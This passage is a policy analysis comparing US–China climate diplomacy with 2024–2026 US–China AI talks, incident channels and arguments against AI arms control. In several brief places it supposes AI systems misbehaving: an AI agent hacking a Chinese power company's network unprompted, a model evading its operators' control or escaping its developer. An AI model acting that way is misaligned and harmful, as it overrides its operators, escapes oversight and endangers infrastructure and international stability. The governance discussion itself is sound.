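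Perlo wants governments to start work on binding rules immediately and to have a text ready before a severe danger becomes concrete. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommends replacing the improvised summits with a more formal structure, and examines how summits choose their hosts, participants and agendas. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers the Kyoto and Paris treaties as possible models.

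These suggestions are sensible, but the climate talks had already adopted most of them. The talks had a permanent secretariat, a yearly conference, expert bodies and a long draft text, but in Copenhagen the leaders set the draft aside and wrote a few pages of their own. Better organisation helps governments that want to agree, but does little to resolve a dispute over who should give up growth first.

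The climate parallel is also weaker on blame. Every tonne that Americans emitted left less room for Indians to emit safely later. American progress in AI has not used up a common supply in the same way, and Chinese engineers have learned a good deal from it. A country that is behind in AI can complain that others are holding it back now, but it has no past grievance comparable to a century of other countries' emissions.

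The more common objection is that AI has two leading powers, while the climate talks had nearly two hundred parties. Perlo concedes this, noting that India, Russia and Brazil matter greatly to global emissions but are unlikely ever to dominate AI. Washington and Beijing could make an AI agreement by themselves. Sudan could not block it, they would not need a voting rule, and neither side could free ride unnoticed.

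An AI agreement between only the United States and China would avoid the obstacle that stopped the Copenhagen accord at three in the morning, but not the one that had weakened it the evening before, when five leaders were in the room and the American and the Chinese mattered most. A two-party agreement would also be easier to end. The Europeans kept Kyoto going for years after the United States abandoned it, but an AI agreement would collapse if either Washington or Beijing left.

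## What United States–China climate statements achieved

Between 2013 and 2023, the United States and China negotiated a series of joint statements on climate change. Only the two governments had to agree on the statements, so no other country could block them the way a handful of countries had blocked the Copenhagen accord. The statements were political and not binding.

### A first deal, on refrigerants

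In June 2013, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, an estate in California. They reached a one-sentence understanding to work through the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, which are refrigerants that warm the climate. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together* (2013) estimated that a worldwide phase-down could, by 2050, prevent emissions equal to about two years of the world's total.

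The choice of treaty mattered most because the ozone treaty would require China to cut HFCs, while the climate convention, which China had preferred, set no limits on it. Obama and Xi compromised by leaving the reporting of HFC emissions with the climate convention. *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart, 2013) treated the compromise as a change in Beijing's position. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a group under the ozone treaty to discuss costs, financing and an amendment.

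By the time of the Sunnylands meeting, the United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing an HFC amendment to the ozone treaty for four years. Adoption took another three years because other countries, especially India, still objected. But the treaty's members could hardly have adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 if China, the largest producer of HFCs, had opposed it. The promise on HFCs was the only joint promise that led to binding limits on both the United States and China.

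### Two targets on the same day

In February 2014 the two governments agreed to share information about their plans for emissions after 2020. Nine months later, in Beijing, Obama and Xi announced their targets together. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it intended to cut its emissions 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible. It also intended to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

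Since Kyoto, each country had used the other's inaction as a reason to wait. Now each had seen the other's plan in advance, and neither had to go first. Their promises were also not conditional on each other, so if one country failed, the other had no formal excuse to stop.

The American target was demanding. Obama had pledged at Copenhagen to cut emissions to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020, an average of just over one percentage point a year, and the new target required about two points a year after that. China promised a date by which its emissions would peak but set no limit on their level, so they could keep growing for 16 years. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that the Chinese would have to do nothing in that time. Senators had made much the same complaint in 1997, but Obama did not need their votes because he was not signing a treaty.

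### Six words in Lima

A month later, negotiators met in Lima to prepare for the 2015 Paris conference and again deadlocked over the division between rich and developing countries. According to Climate Home News' *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal*, Obama's envoy Todd Stern and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, proposed that the new agreement reflect common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances", a phrase from the Beijing announcement.

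Those last six words helped because each side could interpret them differently. Rich countries could say that circumstances change, so China's duties would increase as the country grew, which is the "dynamic" interpretation that C2ES's *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (2015) describes. China could tell other developing countries that the old principle had survived. It belonged to a group of developing countries that had made the principle its first priority in Lima, according to Third World Network (2014), an advocacy group that supports developing countries in the talks.

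Jacobs (2014), writing for Project Syndicate, said that the firewall between the two groups "has been breached". *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (2015), an article on Common Dreams, agreed but argued that this was bad for poor countries, because no one is responsible when everyone is. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Confronting the Elephant in the Room*, thought the phrase had only hidden the dispute without resolving it. This last view is probably the most accurate, but the phrase was enough to let the talks continue, and a year later governments put it into Article 2 of the Paris Agreement almost unchanged.

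In their *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), Obama and Xi also said that the rules for reporting and review should give flexibility to "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities", and nearly the same words went into Article 13 of the Paris Agreement. At Copenhagen, the two governments had quarrelled over whether foreigners could examine China's record at all. The Paris Agreement put all countries under one reporting system, with allowances for those that could not yet meet its requirements.

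### Why Paris has no shared binding target

Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge, whereas targets under the Kyoto Protocol were negotiated. Each country also reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years, which should be stronger than the last. Governments have a legal duty to submit pledges, but not to fulfil them. According to Harvard International Review, the drawbacks are that governments can promise too little and may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

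This design predates the statements by the United States and China. Countries had picked their own targets for the Copenhagen accord, and in Warsaw in 2013 governments had agreed to prepare national contributions for Paris. Obama and Xi published their own targets a year early, which mainly made it easier for others to follow. By the time the Paris conference opened, some 186 countries had submitted plans. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* reports a wide belief that the 2014 and 2015 statements eased the way, though nobody can say how many countries would have submitted plans without them.

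The design also suited Obama because he could join without the Senate's approval. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that one sentence said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. They insisted on "should", because a new legal duty might have required the Senate's approval. The conference's staff read out the change as a correction.

In March 2016 Obama and Xi promised to sign the Paris Agreement on the first possible day, and in September their countries formally joined it together. To take effect, the agreement needed 55 countries with 55 percent of the world's emissions, and the United States and China accounted for about 38 percent of emissions. It took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after the Paris conference, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

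### The first withdrawal, and Taiwan

Four days later Americans elected Donald Trump, who announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. But a country could give notice only after the agreement had applied to it for three years, and then had to wait another year to leave. The American exit therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the next election. Joe Biden brought the country back in on 19 February 2021, as 21st Century Chronicle notes, so the United States was formally outside for only 107 days. If Obama and Xi had moved more slowly in 2016, Trump could have kept the country out for longer. But membership did not oblige him to act on emissions, and his administration spent those years repealing Obama's climate rules.

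The joint statements resumed under President Biden. At the Glasgow conference in November 2021, the two governments surprised other delegations with the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). They promised to set up a working group and to cooperate on measuring methane, a potent greenhouse gas. China said it intended to produce a national methane plan before the 2022 conference. It also promised to reduce its coal use during its 2026–2030 five-year plan, but E3G, a climate think tank, found no new commitment on coal in the text.

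Two months before Glasgow, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had warned the American envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis in a desert of bad relations. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Three days after she arrived, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, the last of which was to suspend climate talks with the United States (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

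China stopped the talks because the United States valued them and stopping them did China little harm, not because either government had changed its mind about the climate. China also cancelled meetings between the two countries' militaries about safety at sea. American and Soviet naval officers kept holding similar meetings even in the worst years of the 1980s, so rivals don't have to use safety talks as leverage in the way China did.

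Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks when they met in Bali that November. A year later, the working group promised in Glasgow still had not started. Kerry and Xie promised again to start it when they issued the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023). They also backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and said that renewables should replace some coal, oil and gas in generating electricity. Weeks later, governments at the Dubai conference adopted the tripling goal and called for a transition away from fossil fuels.

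China also agreed that its next pledge, for 2035, would cover its whole economy and all greenhouse gases, which it had never accepted before. CSIS considers this the most important promise in the statement.

### The second withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The three-year waiting period had already passed. The United Nations dated the notice of withdrawal to 27 January 2025 in *United States of America* (2025), and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

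In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention, and it gave formal notice on 27 February. The United States remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice of the withdrawal (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that no other country has ever announced that it would leave. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would require a new vote in the Senate.

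The United States sent no delegation to the last two climate conferences. At COP30, in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, the other governments reached a modest deal that did not mention fossil fuels. At COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, they failed to agree on the main text. AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that the hosts first proposed a text without fossil fuels, then added a veiled reference to them. The European Union, Panama and several island states rejected it as too weak. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the Europeans for the collapse and write that many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its flaws. Governments adopted narrower decisions, for example on help for countries after climate disasters, but Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls these fairly limited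 or procedural.

American and Chinese envoys might have helped in Antalya by offering wording they had both agreed to, as Stern and Xie did in Lima. But the main dispute in Antalya was between Europe and oil producers such as Saudi Arabia, and wording that suited the United States and China might not have satisfied either side of that dispute.

American policy may soon change again. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and those who attended COP31 in Antalya promised that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Other governments have reason to wonder how long a third American membership would last.

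### What each country would have done anyway

| Promise | Record |
|---|---|
| United States, 2014: emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 by 2025 | About 20 percent below in 2024, then a rise in 2025 |
| China, 2014: carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 | Roughly flat in 2024 and 2025 |
| China, 2014: about 20 percent non-fossil energy by 2030 | Almost 20 percent in 2024 |
| China, 2021: a methane plan before November 2022 | Published in November 2023, with no overall target for cutting emissions |
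| Both, 2023: pledges for 2035 covering all gases | United States: a pledge in December 2024, which Trump abandoned. China: a pledge in September 2025 to cut emissions 7 to 10 percent below their peak |

The United States missed the target it announced in 2014, and China is likely to meet its own early. The joint announcement contributed little to either result. Obama planned to reach the American target mainly through the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon dioxide emissions from power stations to 32 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in February 2016, and it never took effect. Power station emissions still fell to that level in 2019, because natural gas, wind and solar power had become cheap.

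China had its own reasons to act. In 2013, the year before the Beijing announcement, it restricted new coal-fired power stations around its largest cities to reduce air pollution. It also wanted to import less fuel and to lead the world in making solar panels, batteries and electric cars. The government had already chosen this course when Obama arrived, but the announcement may have helped officials who favoured faster change.

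The months when China suspended the talks are the best evidence that the two countries set their domestic climate policies separately from them. Two days after the suspension, the US Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. China installed more solar power in 2022 than in any earlier year. In 2025, Congress repealed much of the American law's support for clean energy, again for domestic reasons.

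American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, according to a United Nations study reported in *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026). The causes included a cold winter and data centres for AI, according to *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026). The UN study projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their current pledges, well above the Paris goal.

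United States–China climate statements did much more for international agreements than for emissions at home. They helped bring HFCs under a binding treaty, gave the Paris negotiators wording they could all accept, and brought the Paris Agreement into force early. In each case, a larger negotiation was already under way and needed the cooperation of the two biggest emitters. AI has summits but no comparable treaty talks, so a joint statement on AI would have less to advance. If each government chose its own pledges, the statement would probably contain only the restraint each had already planned.

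Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that climate cooperation shrank under Trump because it had depended on the two countries' leaders. Li contrasts it with joint research on AI safety, which private foundations pay for and which has continued without official support. That makes research ties harder to cut off, though Li accepts that they don't commit either government to anything.

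Climate policy also survived the American withdrawals better than an AI agreement might survive a similar withdrawal. China kept building wind and solar power after the United States left (Sadasivam 2025), because it profits from clean energy whatever the United States does. A government that had slowed its AI companies under a joint promise would have much less reason to keep restraining them once its rival withdrew.

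## United States–China statements on AI and the case for limited steps

There are no AI treaty talks for joint statements to contribute to, and some American policy analysts think Washington and Beijing should not aim for a treaty now. These analysts favour regular talks between experts and a few narrow understandings, while each country works on safety for its own reasons.

### Safety work in parallel

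Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, expects each government to make its most important decisions at home. Each would keep building more powerful AI but also try to reduce the risks, because it believed its own security required this whatever the other did. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible now and treats them as a bonus.

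Talks under this plan would have two purposes. They could make AI safer in both countries, reducing the chance of an accident that crosses borders. The two sides might, for example, share warnings of new threats or ways of testing whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade its operators' control. Talks would also let each side know roughly what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety work tend to assume the rival has given it up in order to win.

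The earlier assurance game shows how knowledge alone could change a decision. In that game, restraint is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is more likely than not to show restraint too. With the same payoffs, if Washington puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.3, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3, so it races. If a year of talks raises its estimate to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so it holds back even though neither side has promised anything. This works only if the contest is an assurance game and not a prisoner's dilemma.

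Sheehan claims that a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a problem, but does not expect Americans to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". The claim seems right, but having thought hard about a problem is weak evidence of what a government will do. Soviet scientists understood the dangers of biological weapons very well and still made them secretly after the 1972 ban.

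Sharing safety methods can also help a rival build better AI, because a test for a dangerous ability may contain hints about how to create that ability. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is worth giving even to an adversary. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure either quantity so exactly. In the study by Stafford and colleagues, safety work sometimes led racers to deploy immature systems sooner, which is a reason for caution.

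Both countries would have knowledge to share. American researchers have worked on the safety of advanced models for longer, but China has more experience of regulating AI. Its regulators make companies register and test their models. They have set rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots, and are starting to regulate AI agents. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how China's system works, but does not want the United States to copy a system that began as a means of controlling information.

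Sheehan argues that if Chinese officials offer more safety work only in return for looser export controls, the Americans should walk away, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do the work half-heartedly.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose frequent meetings of technical experts, with no negotiation or exchange of concessions. Experts from the relevant agencies would compare how they test models and limit the damage models can do. They would start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could cripple essential services. Limits on releasing models might come later, once the two governments had recovered a minimum of trust.

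MacCarthy and Schonander cite two proposals that go further, but think both ask too much of the next round of talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to agree on red lines for matters such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

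MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude three subjects from the talks: export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models. The last exclusion fits poorly with the purpose of the new talks, which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described in May 2026 as making sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them, including criminals. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that experts could still work together on safeguards that are harder to remove, but they accept that nobody has solved that problem.

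### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint text. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and they called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither side announced a second round.

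MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. The United States sent what they call technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

The contrast was probably less sharp than that. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, but neither was an engineer. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator played a supporting role on the Chinese side. The newsletter offers a better explanation, which is that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw the talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, much as it had seen the climate talks. That is worrying because China suspended the climate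 talks in 2022 over Taiwan.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments then announced, in nearly identical words, that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They did not define "human control", say how either side would demonstrate it, or arrange further talks about it.

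### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the return of AI talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic set up a programme to help other organisations protect themselves, which grew to include 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. China now had to worry about attacks using a kind of model that it could not examine.

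Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Both sides confirmed that there would be talks, but the description of a protocol and its purpose came from Bessent. Neither side said who would attend.

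The work went to the officials who were already negotiating over trade. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai consider this practical because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel. They also expect the talks to lean towards trade and to cover export controls. Sheehan and the Brookings writers warned against a similar arrangement. Officials who are bargaining over tariffs and chips will find it hard to keep safety out of the bargain.

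Some of the more detailed discussion has taken place outside government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of think tanks and universities that brings together American and Chinese experts to discuss shared dangers. Sheehan suggests using such meetings for the less sensitive subjects.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September, more than two years after the Geneva talks. Before the meeting, Chen (2026) described the talks in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

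Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of AI, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. At the end of the visit, each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI, and the Chinese passage is in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

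| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

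The two passages differ little except in what they call the technology. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term. Beijing said only that it respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

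The difference in terms could affect whether one government alerts the other after an accident. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Under a narrow definition, an American official might not count an accident with an ordinary model as an SI incident, while a Chinese official would consider it an AI incident and expect a call.

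Neither government defined "incident". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans had proposed an alert system in the New York talks for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House left the reference to national security out of its published text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

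If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network without being instructed to, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an American attack. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but the company would first have to notice the break-in and tell the American government. American officials would then have to admit to a rival that an American system was out of control. Without an agreed rule about when to call, they would be tempted to wait.

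The two governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Japanese service, Guo Jiakun said two days after the Chinese text appeared that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance but was ready to keep talking to Washington. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the financial news service Wallstreetcn.

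Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each country needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. Without them, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the summit brought no major breakthrough, but the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

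The American step closest to Sheehan's idea was domestic. On the day Trump signed the order about terminology, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, without asking China to do the same first.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that they wanted to avoid misunderstandings between their systems. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of the speech, also notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

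Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. This time Trump said they had agreed on the need for some guardrails, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The word "guardrails" could cover anything from a filter on a chatbot to a limit on training, so engineers and officials can't learn from the announcement what to do differently.

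The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own remark, not as something the two men agreed. In the same account, Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Trump also opposed worldwide AI rules during the visit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

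The most specific claim came a day later, from Bessent alone. He said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions".

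Those two phrases differ greatly in scope. A ship's defences may have to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, and a rule about any decision would require a person to approve each shot. A rule about major actions would not affect those defences or most drones. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe a general who plans an operation or a clerk who presses a key when prompted by a machine. Neither government included the agreement in its written statements after the meeting, so no text can settle these questions.

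Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. Xi had spoken about human control in both September and November, and in Lima China had accepted similar wording about nuclear weapons. But an agreement that only one side has described is easy for the other side to deny or remember differently.

It is also unclear what happened to the exchange due in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session between AI officials. The two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips remain unresolved.

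### The Lima statement as a test

The Lima statement is the best test of whether such understandings are worth having, because it is specific, both governments published it, and two years have passed since then.

The commitment to human control of nuclear decisions required very little of either side. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for these decisions, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to make the same promise. China's leaders have always kept tight control of their nuclear weapons and had no evident wish to hand any of it to a machine. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not whether to follow the policy. This was a harmony game, in which each side prefers restraint whatever the other does.

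China shifted its position slightly to make the statement. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, about 60 countries had endorsed principles for military AI, and China had declined to join them. Beijing was evidently more willing to make a joint statement with the American president than to endorse principles that others had written.

Neither country can check whether the other is keeping its word. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but no satellite can show what software runs in a command bunker, and even an inspector inside would learn little. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still let AI interpret radar signals, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend targets. A president with ten minutes to respond would formally be in control but might have no practical way to question the AI's recommendation.

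The statement has led to little so far. Biden left office nine weeks later without a second round of the Geneva talks. The two governments started talking again in 2026, but probably because of Claude Mythos rather than the statement. If the account Bessent gave in a television interview is right, they have now extended their promise of human control from nuclear weapons to major military action in general, though only the nuclear promise is in writing.

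The Lima statement may still help officials in either country who want to resist automation, since they can quote their own president. But it is poor evidence that Washington and Beijing could agree on a limit that either would dislike.

### Would a modest start be enough?

Critics usually object that United States–China statements on AI are not legally binding. Either government can ignore them, or use them to look responsible while it keeps developing AI rapidly. Supporters of limited steps can reply that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not limit weapons either, and few people now think it was a waste of effort.

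The reply is fair, but the hotline agreement was much more detailed than anything Washington and Beijing have published on AI. American and Soviet negotiators specified the circuits, the cable's route and the equipment at each end, and the line was working about ten weeks after they signed. Nearly seven weeks after the September summit, Bessent still described the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

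The 1963 hotline did not lead to that summer's test ban, which was already under negotiation. A 1971 agreement is a more useful precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They settled what they had to report eight years after agreeing to the hotline. An AI channel needs a similar rule, and writing one would not require either side to slow its AI development. The rule might cover a model that has escaped its developer's control or a cyberattack that neither government ordered.

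Even a well-defined channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, but China refused. The September promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible" may show that China now sees more value in such calls.

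## The case against an AI agreement with a rival

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue and an incident channel on AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) does not count them as arms control because they have no means of enforcement or verification. They do not require either country to slow its AI development. Sceptics worry more about a possible later agreement to limit AI itself, which they fear the United States would keep and China would break.

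### How far each critic would go

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects limits on AI altogether. Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They want the US government to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and talent, and to develop American AI as fast as possible.

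*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms. Its only objection is to American officials signing anything enforceable.

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia before leading policy on Chinese AI under Biden. He thinks the United States and China will eventually need an agreement, because a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten both. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith while it believes it can catch up.

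| | Talks with China | Binding limits on AI | What Washington should do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | No use for talks on limits | Never | Cut off China's supplies and race |
| R Street Institute | Yes, with technical experts | No | Leave American developers free |
| McGuire | Yes, on safety alone | Later, once China doubts it can catch up | Close every gap in the export controls |

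### Why a limit might bind only one side

The country that is behind gains most from a pause. In May, McGuire put the American lead at eight months. If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese ones secretly carried on at their usual pace, China would come out ahead. Even talks that set no limits could help China catch up. McGuire thinks Beijing sees such talks as a way to get technology, and cites its complaints in Geneva in 2024 about chip controls. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a channel with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

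Dodge and Hochberg argue that American law makes the imbalance worse. Courts and regulators would hold American companies to a treaty, they say, while Communist Party officials would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Dodge and Hochberg add that a country that obeys a ban stops learning about the banned technology, while one that cheats keeps learning.

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a Cold War arms treaty, because negotiators then could count missile silos. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is a poor guide to what it can do. The R Street Institute concludes that AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage, and that a research programme that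 obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it.

Some people who want AI governance share part of this view. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to the most general AI, and proposes new arrangements instead, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

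The sceptics' best historical evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975. When it signed, it was starting a huge expansion of a germ weapons programme that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

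Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine business. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who became its first deputy chief in 1988, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and writes that the health and agriculture ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB all took part. The cover was convincing because Biopreparat really did make medicines. A factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and satellites could photograph the buildings but not the contents of the tanks.

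An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Western governments learned the truth from defectors. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of secret laboratories working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). The programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major confronted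 Gorbachev about it. Alibek defected in 1992.

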